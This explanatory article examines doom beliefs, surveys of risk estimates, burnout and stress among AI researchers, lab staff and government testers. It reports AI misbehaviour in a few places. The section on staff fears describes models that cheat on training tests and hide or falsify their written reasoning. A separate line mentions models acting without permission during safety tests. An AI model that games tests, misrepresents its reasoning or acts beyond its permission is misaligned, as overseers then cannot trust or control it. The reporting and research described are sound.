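# Doomerism and anxiety among AI researchers: wellbeing, online risk talk and career decisions

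## Who worries about AI catastrophe, and where they talk about it

AI doomerism is an informal and often hostile name for the view that artificial intelligence will probably kill humanity or take away its control over its own future. Milder versions of this view are common among people who build AI systems or study their risks. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the same fear, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

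The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is much older than today's AI companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines and leaves human intelligence far behind. For decades afterwards, mainly philosophers and a few programmers took an interest in the danger. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

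### Terms

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world where people survive but never again decide anything important. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the fear that people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of systems that evade oversight and resist shutdown.

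P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The highest figure Scribner collected was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's methods, gave no number but called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some estimates refer to literal extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and only some specify a date. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

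Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work; "short timelines" means within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a poll from April and May of that year, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, talk about shorter timelines. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of them in July 2026, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Timelines probably affect strain as much as P(doom) does, since living with a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over a century is different from living with a 10% chance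 before one's children leave school.

Doomerism is the most contested of these words. Technology investors who want faster development, and politicians who oppose regulating it, use "doomer" against researchers and campaigners who warn of extinction. So do some critics who think extinction talk draws attention away from harms already under way. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, keeps the word in quotation marks and observes that many of the "doomers" are the people building the systems. Many people given the label reject it. It covers both someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 99%, and it suggests resignation, though many of them work to prevent that outcome. It also treats an argument about AI as a matter of temperament, which makes it an awkward term to use when studying mental health.

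### The people

Concern among frontier lab staff extends well beyond the safety teams to capabilities researchers, who make the models more powerful. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement warns of progress outrunning human understanding and control but does not mention extinction, so a signature does not imply a high P(doom). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned, though this is an insider's impression rather than a count.

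AI safety researchers do research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some, like Hubinger and Marks, work inside the labs. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Others work in universities and nonprofits, many of which get money or recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known safety researchers, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

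Government testers form a much smaller group. The most prominent of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, some before release. They see dangerous capabilities early, but as civil servants they are probably less free than lab staff to post on X how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Academics dominate the surveys. They and staff of other research organisations made up 77% of respondents to the University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Many of them apply AI in another science or study its social effects, and have never worked on a frontier model. Surveys that recruit published authors miss people who have not yet published, who can include students and those still deciding whether to enter the field. These surveys also group the few government testers they reach with everyone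 else in the public sector.

### The places

Much of the written argument takes place on the sites of two linked communities, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong grew out of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Effective Altruism Forum serves the movement of that name. On both sites, readers vote posts and comments up or down, established users' votes carry more weight, and the front page favours recent, high-scoring posts. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of researchers' forecasts copied across from another site, scored 176 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Criticism can also score well there, at least when it is methodological. A reader's comment that doubted the survey because unworried researchers might never have opened it scored 63.

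Posts on X spread through reposts, replies and a feed that ranks them by the response they are likely to draw, and they reach people with no background in the subject. Hubinger's post became a national story within days, and CBS News (2026) ran it under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Podcasts spend an hour or more on the same material. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* has a segment on experts' predictions of extinction.

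Conferences bring together researchers who worry about AI catastrophe and those who don't. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, draws on a report by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* to describe talk of doom at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a keynote there that researchers were worrying about the wrong dangers. When someone in the audience objected that nearer dangers, such as chatbot addiction, were already familiar, Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Reisner's impression was that many developers think about tangible problems while prominent figures discuss imagined ones. If so, the opinions a newcomer hears on stage are not representative of the audience's views.

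### How many researchers are worried

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. It was 10% when the question named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same medians from a much larger sample surveyed in October 2023. The means were higher, at 16% and 19%, because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the *FAQ* on its methods lists the results as "coming soon".

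O'Donovan and colleagues found less alarm. Only 3.4% of the researchers who answered their open question named existential risk as their main worry. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 round | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
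| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints |
| Incentive | $50 payments | None |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% started; about 4% reached the final dataset |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median 5%, or 10% for loss of control | 3.4% named existential risk |

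Most of the gap comes from differences in the surveys' questions. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but regards a flood of misinformation as certain could name misinformation as her greatest worry. Her answers would add to the concern about extinction in the first survey but not in the second. AI Impacts' own respondents answered similarly. When asked to rate eleven scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

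The UCL team's figure for existential risk was also lower because the team coded alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though both overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. The three categories total at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall under several codes. Among researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not.

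The AI Impacts question has the opposite bias. It requires a probability of extinction from people who may hardly have considered it, and such estimates are unstable. One group was asked about AI causing extinction in any way, and another only about extinction through loss of control. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole format because they think it treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty.

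The result may also depend on who replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard reply more often. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that some of the answers behind the 5% median came from people with no worked-out view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, similarly found that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The UCL survey is at least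 as open to bias in who replied, because it had a lower response rate and offered no payment to attract people with little interest in the subject.

Other samples show how much the answer depends on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in prediction contests) and 3% among AI experts, according to the journal version of the AI Impacts paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median answer in the 40–60% range before the talks began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and neither are people who choose to work on AI risk.

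Both large surveys are now old for such a fast-moving field. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), experts gave a median chance of 2% that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Concern may have risen, but the questions differ too much to prove it.

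### Worry, burnout and disorder

None of these surveys measured how respondents felt. Karanam, who coded the UCL answers, says the question was about what keeps researchers up at night, but the team did not ask about sleep. Someone with a P(doom) of 25% may be less distressed than someone with a P(doom) of 2%.

Worry is an ordinary state, and it may be proportionate to the danger. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and lost effectiveness after prolonged work stress. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and it also occurs in jobs unrelated to catastrophic risk. An anxiety disorder is a clinical diagnosis with set criteria. For generalised anxiety disorder, the standard American manual requires excessive worry on most days for at least six months that the person finds hard to control, along with symptoms such as restlessness or poor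 sleep, and marked distress or impairment. It is hard to judge whether worry about AI is excessive, because researchers disagree about how large the danger is.

A high questionnaire score can suggest a disorder, but only a clinician's assessment can establish one, and people who report burnout in a survey have usually applied the word to themselves. The same caution applies to a 2026 survey of distress among people working on AI risk, and even more to press coverage. Landymore calls AI insiders "paranoid and miserable" based on what researchers said at a conference, without any clinical assessment.

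## What surveys show about distress among people working on AI risk

The most detailed recent figures on how people working on existential risk feel come from a small survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran in 2026. Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, presented them in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to choose careers working on problems such as AI risk. The interview came out the same day as a self-help book he co-wrote. The interviewer said neither of them was an expert on the overlap between mental health and existential risk.

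### Greenberg's survey

The team surveyed people working on causes that effective altruists consider especially important, including existential risk from AI and other sources, animal welfare, and building the effective altruism movement. The number who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. The interviewer, Rodriguez (2026), gives the sample as approximately 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

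They chose the psychological problems they faced in their work from a list, and the median respondent chose six.

| Problem | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for one's job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
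| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (one's own or other people's) | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said such problems hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. One respondent wrote that because the world's needs are practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Another described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

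The burnout figure is based on respondents' own descriptions and includes anyone with "some experience" of burnout, which Greenberg said could range from losing motivation to being too stressed to function. It may also include people who recovered years ago.

Greenberg also reported that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, and concluded that most were struggling but did not have a disorder. Rodriguez found this surprising because nearly half the group had thought about cutting back or leaving, and asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something. That is hard to judge because Greenberg did not say how many people scored above the threshold for either condition. Four of the 80 respondents would be "very few", but 5% is not unusually low for adults in general. The 29% who chose hopelessness or depression from a list do not contradict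 Greenberg's claim, because people could choose an item however mild or brief the feeling was.

Respondents mentioned some problems much less often when they weren't prompted with a list. While 22% chose fear of death from the list, only about 9% raised it in their open-ended answers. Loneliness and relationship difficulties came up in about 13% of open-ended answers, less than half the share who chose either one from the list. A list reminds people of problems they had forgotten and makes minor ones easy to include, whereas people answering an open question mostly mention what bothers them most. The median of six problems is probably higher than it would have been without a list.

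The survey also made it difficult to report a benefit. Respondents rated how hard the work had been on their mental health, on a scale that started at no difficulty. A couple of people objected that they could not say the work had improved their mental health. For at least one of them, hopelessness had been a major problem before they started and had largely gone away since. Other respondents said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the danger.

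### Margin of error and selection bias

Of those who answered the burnout question, 59% reported burnout. If 80 people answered and they were a random sample of everyone working on these causes, the standard error would be the square root of 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 80, or about 0.055. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or about 11 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 48% and 70%. The margin would be about 12 points with 60 respondents and 9 points with 110.

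Although 52% of respondents said their effectiveness had suffered, the true share could easily be less than half of the workforce. The order of burnout, guilt and anxiety in the table means very little, though loneliness does seem less common than burnout.

The larger problem is that the 80 respondents chose to answer a survey about the psychological difficulty of their work, so they were not a random sample, and the margin of error does not account for this. Suppose that people with burnout were twice as likely to take part as people without it. Of every 100 respondents, 59 have burnout and 41 do not. Halving the 59 to correct for the difference leaves 29.5 people with burnout for every 41 without, a true rate of about 42%. If people with burnout were instead half as likely to take part, perhaps because exhausted people ignore surveys, the true rate would be about 74%. Both figures fall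 outside the margin of error.

A bigger survey would not fix this if the team recruited people in the same way. With 8,000 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, but the result could still be 17 points too high.

The survey seems more likely to overstate distress than to understate it, because earlier mental health surveys of effective altruists attracted many people who were already struggling. Two gaps make this less certain. People who quit the survey partway may have been the most distressed, if the questions upset them, or the least distressed, if they saw no point in continuing. The survey also missed people whose distress had already driven them out of this work, so the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving does not include those who actually left.

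A single survey also cannot show that the work caused the distress. People who worry a lot may be more likely to take catastrophic risks seriously and to look for a job preventing them. Greenberg described himself as a lifelong worrier who expects to always have "a worrier brain". Separating the two explanations would require following people from before they entered the field.

### How other workers compare

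Greenberg's survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these rates are unusual. Surveys of other workers used different questions and samples, but they give a rough idea of what is normal. TELUS Health (2026), which sells health services to employers, surveyed Australian workers in early 2026. In that survey, 32% felt isolated and 28% felt depressed, almost the same as the 32% and 29% in Greenberg's. A smaller share of the Australians reported anxiety (35%, compared with 54%) or felt that their mental health was harming their work (32%, compared with 52%).

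This suggests that people working on catastrophic risks may be no more prone to loneliness and low mood than workers generally, but more prone to worry and trouble working. The comparison is only suggestive because the Australians were not matched to Greenberg's respondents by age, education or occupation. Early-career academics also report rates close to those of Greenberg's respondents, so insecure, competitive jobs may account for much of the strain.

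Distress has also been rising outside AI safety. ASIS International's *Flourishing, Languishing, or Struggling?* (2026) describes a survey of 19,000 people in 18 countries by the insurer AXA, in which 46% were languishing or struggling mentally, six points more than in 2022. Among respondents to a survey by Lenny's Newsletter (2026), a publication for technology workers, burnout had risen by 11 points in a year, and four in ten feared losing their jobs. Burnout among AI safety researchers might therefore have increased even if their views on extinction had not changed.

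### The missing result for AI safety, and an estimate of lost work

Greenberg gave no separate figures for people working on AI, and the causes in his sample could affect people quite differently. People working on factory farming confront suffering that is already happening, while those working on AI risk are preparing for a catastrophe that may never come. If one group is more distressed than the other, the combined percentages are inaccurate for both.

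A widely read post on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless presented the figures as evidence that mental health problems are fairly common among people working on AI safety. Its author acknowledged in a footnote that the sample also included people outside AI safety. He or she assumed that the AI safety respondents were similar or possibly worse off, "but I haven't checked". Some commenters left out this caveat and discussed the percentages as results for AI safety workers.

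The author also asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, for a rough estimate of how much work the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. The author "only quickly skimmed" the model's report, but thought the conclusion was fairly reasonable and guessed the true loss was larger.

This is weak evidence, because Greenberg's survey recorded whether people thought their effectiveness had suffered, not how much less they had produced. Any estimate has to get that number from somewhere else, and the result depends heavily on it. If the problems affect 52% of the workforce and each affected person loses an average of 12.5% of their output, the field loses 6.5%. If the average loss is 6%, the total is about 3%, and if it is 25%, the total is 13%. People could easily disagree about the average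 loss by enough to cover the model's whole interval. An interval of this kind differs from a margin of error because it mostly reflects the estimator's assumptions, which nobody seems to have checked.

One reply to the post noted that people who think the stakes are enormous often change careers and work very hard because of that belief, which also makes them anxious. A researcher who became less worried might sleep better but work fewer hours. This is another reason the estimate is a poor guide to how much the field would gain by reducing distress.

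*EA Mental Health Survey* analyses answers that Danica Willbanks collected from 303 effective altruists in 2018. In the previous two weeks, they had together worked 16,737 hours and missed 1,758 because of mental health problems and 1,899 for other reasons. Mental health problems therefore accounted for 8.6% of the hours worked or missed, or nearly six hours per person. This doesn't include work that people did badly or slowly because they were unwell.

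That is somewhat higher than Fable 5's estimate, but the sample was not typical. 45% of respondents had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, whereas the national rates cited in the analysis do not exceed about 25% in any country. The gap is partly because more people have had a diagnosis at some point than are ill at any one time. The analysis concludes that selection must also have played a part, but it could not determine whether people with mental disorders were drawn to effective altruism or to the survey. Either way, the hours lost by this group cannot be applied to AI safety workers eight years later, and the similarity between 8.6% and 6–7% is no reason to trust either number.

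### Larger surveys of effective altruists

General surveys of the effective altruism movement have an advantage over these, because people do not need an interest in mental health to take part. In *EA Survey 2022*, Willem Sleegers and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked whether experiences with the movement and its ideas had improved or harmed respondents' mental health. About 37% said it had improved, 36% that it had stayed about the same, 13.6% that it had become somewhat worse and 2.8% that it had become much worse. The 2024 results were similar, with 14% reporting harm. In both rounds, people more involved in the movement were more likely to report a change in either direction.

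These results seem much more positive than Greenberg's, but the two do not necessarily conflict. A researcher can find her job exhausting and still believe that effective altruism has given her friends and a purpose she would otherwise lack. Sleegers and Moss asked for an overall judgement, in which benefits can offset drawbacks, while Greenberg's list included only drawbacks. An overall judgement is hard to make accurately, however, because nobody knows how they would have felt if they had never joined.

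The 2022 data also allow a crude test of whether concern about the far future goes with worse mental health. For *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team asked Moss to compare respondents who prioritise long-term causes, including AI risk, with those who prioritise nearer-term causes such as global poverty. Moss found no significant difference in how the two groups thought the movement had affected them. If fear of extinction were seriously harming most people who have it, some difference should have appeared.

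The test has several weaknesses. It compares people by the causes they favour, so it includes many who have never worked on AI, and the long-term group includes people worried mainly about pandemics or nuclear war. The data also predate most of the recent alarm about AI, and the team said the results might have changed as concern about existential risk grew. The team also expected the survey to under-represent people who had bad experiences and left. It knew of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement.

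Two later surveys asked about mental health directly, but neither was designed to show how common problems are. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* draws on 352 responses to a survey about the experiences of people who were already struggling, and found that depression and anxiety were their most common problems. The 2023 survey was open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity, and fewer than 200 people took it. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas) reported an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10, compared with a European Union average of 7.3 in 2018. Respondents also estimated that they worked nearly 15 fewer hours a week than they had planned, yet 58% rated their mental health as good or better. The report warns that people who were struggling were probably more likely to respond, and that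 its figures cannot be used to estimate prevalence in the wider community.

Advertising may explain some of this bias. The designers promoted the 2023 survey on the main community sites, but also heavily in groups interested in mental health and productivity. In early 2026 Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy courses for effective altruists, opened a new survey inviting people who care about "doing your best work, and staying well while doing it". It promised to publish community-wide results, but the invitation will probably attract an unusual group again.

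### Evidence about AI safety workers specifically

A 2024 survey of AI safety people in Australia and New Zealand sampled a more relevant population. Two thirds of respondents said they often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. About half that share chose loneliness in Greenberg's survey, which asked about problems caused by work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many people who sometimes feel lonely would not attribute it to their work. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand are also far from San Francisco and London, where much of the field is concentrated, so they have fewer colleagues nearby. The result is therefore more useful as a record of one small community two years ago than as an estimate for the field today.

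Other datasets are large but don't show how distressed people working on AI risk are. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took a survey of the blog's readers, who overlap with LessWrong's. About 5,500 agreed to share their answers publicly, so an outside researcher could compare readers who work on AI with the rest, but no such analysis seems to exist. Follow-up studies of people who complete AI safety fellowships mostly record whether they found work in the field, and leave out how they feel about it. Most of the public evidence on staff at frontier labs, who may be missing from Greenberg's sample altogether, consists of personal accounts and press stories, including reports of sick leave.

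Writers have filled the gap by comparing AI safety with other occupations. *Knowing too much alone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people in AI safety and governance may resemble climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated and who had few people around them who could discuss it calmly. Its author had found no study of distress in AI safety specifically and acknowledges that the argument rests on analogy.

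*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), an academic paper, compares the work of red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful output so that developers can fix the weaknesses, with that of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and borrows protective measures from those professions. These comparisons help anticipate what might go wrong, but they cannot show how many red-teamers are distressed. They also concern strain from handling disturbing material, which is different from anxiety about AI risk. A tester who spends the day prompting a model for descriptions of violence could be badly affected by them while believing that the chance of human extinction is close to zero.

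## Stress inside AI companies and government testing teams

The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026, in *AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society*, that several staff at AISI, the British government's testing institute, were on leave with stress or in counselling. Four people familiar with the situation blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models and alarm at the models' growing capabilities. They also mentioned how fast the technology was spreading, according to *'Are we making a monster?'* (Lee, 2026), a summary in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

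AISI's schedule depends largely on when companies finish their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testing may have taken longer, since AISI could have had the model before the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely, so a mistake would have been embarrassing.

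The causes that the four people gave are hard to separate, because each new model brings both a deadline and new evidence of what AI can do. If a tester recovers once the report is out, the schedule was probably the cause, while alarm about AI better explains why she still can't sleep a month later. By then, however, the next model may have arrived with another deadline.

The article does not show how common the problem is at AISI. Five people on leave would be 10% of a team of 50 but less than 2% of an organisation of 300, and most large employers have someone off with stress at any given time. Counselling is weaker evidence than leave, because some people use it to stay well. Leave can be stronger evidence than the self-described burnout in most surveys, because in Britain anyone off sick for more than seven days normally needs a note from a doctor or another health professional.

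The four sources had good reasons to stay anonymous, since civil servants could lose their jobs for discussing colleagues' health or unreleased models. But readers cannot tell whether the sources were on leave themselves, managed people who were, or had all heard about it from the same colleague. A newspaper with four sources probably got the basic facts right. The sources' explanation for the stress is less certain, because it is an opinion and possibly second-hand. AISI's sickness records could show whether its staff take more stress leave than other civil servants, but not how much of that leave was due to fear of AI.

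### Long hours

The evidence about working hours at frontier labs is better, because several newsrooms have reported on them and some employees gave their names. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several compared their circumstances to war, according to the version in the Indian newspaper Mint (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*).

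Employees gave the BBC a similar account in August 2026. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Someone who works 90 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day for everything else. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment.

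One former OpenAI employee described working at least 70 hours most weeks, with regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except during intense periods before a release. Because the employee still builds AI, the shorter hours suggest that much of the pressure came from how OpenAI organised its work.

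Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that internal engineering systems had failed more often after the company shifted computing resources to AI projects. Engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. Shali has slept better and been healthier since leaving. The AI boom caused this strain, but it affected people who were not building AI models and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

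Many of the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they repeatedly said they chose to work these hours. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying there was no "natural stopping point". Sewak described having good ideas, knowing it was "a competition against time", and not wanting to leave any of them unexplored.

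Pressure from leadership also makes working long hours less of a free choice. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). An employee who works 40 hours after hearing this may reasonably worry about her next performance review.

The highest figures describe leading researchers or short periods of intense work, so they are weak evidence of an ordinary employee's usual hours. They may also be somewhat too high, since comparisons with time diaries show that people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate their hours. Even a 65-hour week would exhaust many people, though, and a survey respondent who ticks "burnout" could be describing the effect of those hours without being afraid of AI.

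### Fear of what the companies are building

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests.

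They were particularly worried about two problems. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models increasingly hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

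Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious those risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training for more security work, the spokesperson added. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff are worried, and Anthropic's agreed with staff that the hardest safety work is still to come.

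The article is good evidence of a serious debate, but not of how many employees share the fear. It had only two dozen sources, some of them outsiders, and the two companies have thousands of staff. When the sources say "many", they are giving their impression of what colleagues think. People who want a slowdown also have more reason to call a reporter than people who are content. Fortune (2026) reported that some sceptics suspect the companies' own warnings are partly meant to make their products seem all-powerful.

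Named employees have spoken publicly about their concerns, which makes it unlikely that all of this is invention or marketing. In February 2026, Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). In September, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote about asking for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and not being sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 1,300 AI company employees who had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

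Researchers had concrete reasons for alarm in 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted without permission several times, including during the AI Security Institute's own tests (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026)).

None of this shows that the people involved are unwell. Jacob Coxon came closer to describing emotions when he told the BBC that staff were "genuinely frightened" (The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026)), but he was speaking for former colleagues.

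Therapists offer more direct evidence. In April 2026, several in the San Francisco area told the SF Standard, a local news site, that demand from technology workers had risen sharply and that their existential despair had deepened. One had many patients who feared that the technology they were building might harm humanity and doubted that their companies were careful enough. Candice Thompson, a psychotherapist in Silicon Valley, said that a client who announced the end of the world would once have clearly needed clinical intervention, but therapists now have to take such fears seriously. *'AI colleagues' are making people depressed* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises these interviews.

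In a later interview with Mousicos (2026), *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI*, Thompson instead emphasised talk of job losses, the need to keep earning, and employers that had abruptly become AI companies, which left some staff uneasy about what they now worked on. Thompson's clients include founders and executives as well as ordinary employees, and few are likely to be AI safety researchers. Therapists also see only people who seek help, so they can describe what distressed clients talk about but can't estimate how many of those clients' colleagues are distressed.

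### Disturbing material in adversarial testing

Red-teamers face a different kind of strain. To test whether a model will write propaganda for a violent movement, a tester has to pose as someone who wants it, try different approaches until the model complies, record the result and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper by researchers at Northwestern University and Microsoft Research, calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it differs from content moderation because testers help create the disturbing material instead of only reviewing it.

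Knowing that the exchange is artificial may not protect red-teamers much from stress. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Their bodies showed signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the learner only by text. This result is more relevant to red-teamers because they often work with text.

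Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, a constant alertness to danger that prevents rest. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job, because doing it well meant thinking like an abuser or an extremist.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* collected no new data. Much of its evidence about red-teamers comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the University of Minnesota and Microsoft Research. In mid-2023 they surveyed 67 people who handled online or AI-generated content and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming, and most of those did other content work too. The researchers found participants through companies and personal referrals. This sample can show that red teaming harms some people,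 but it is too small to show how many.

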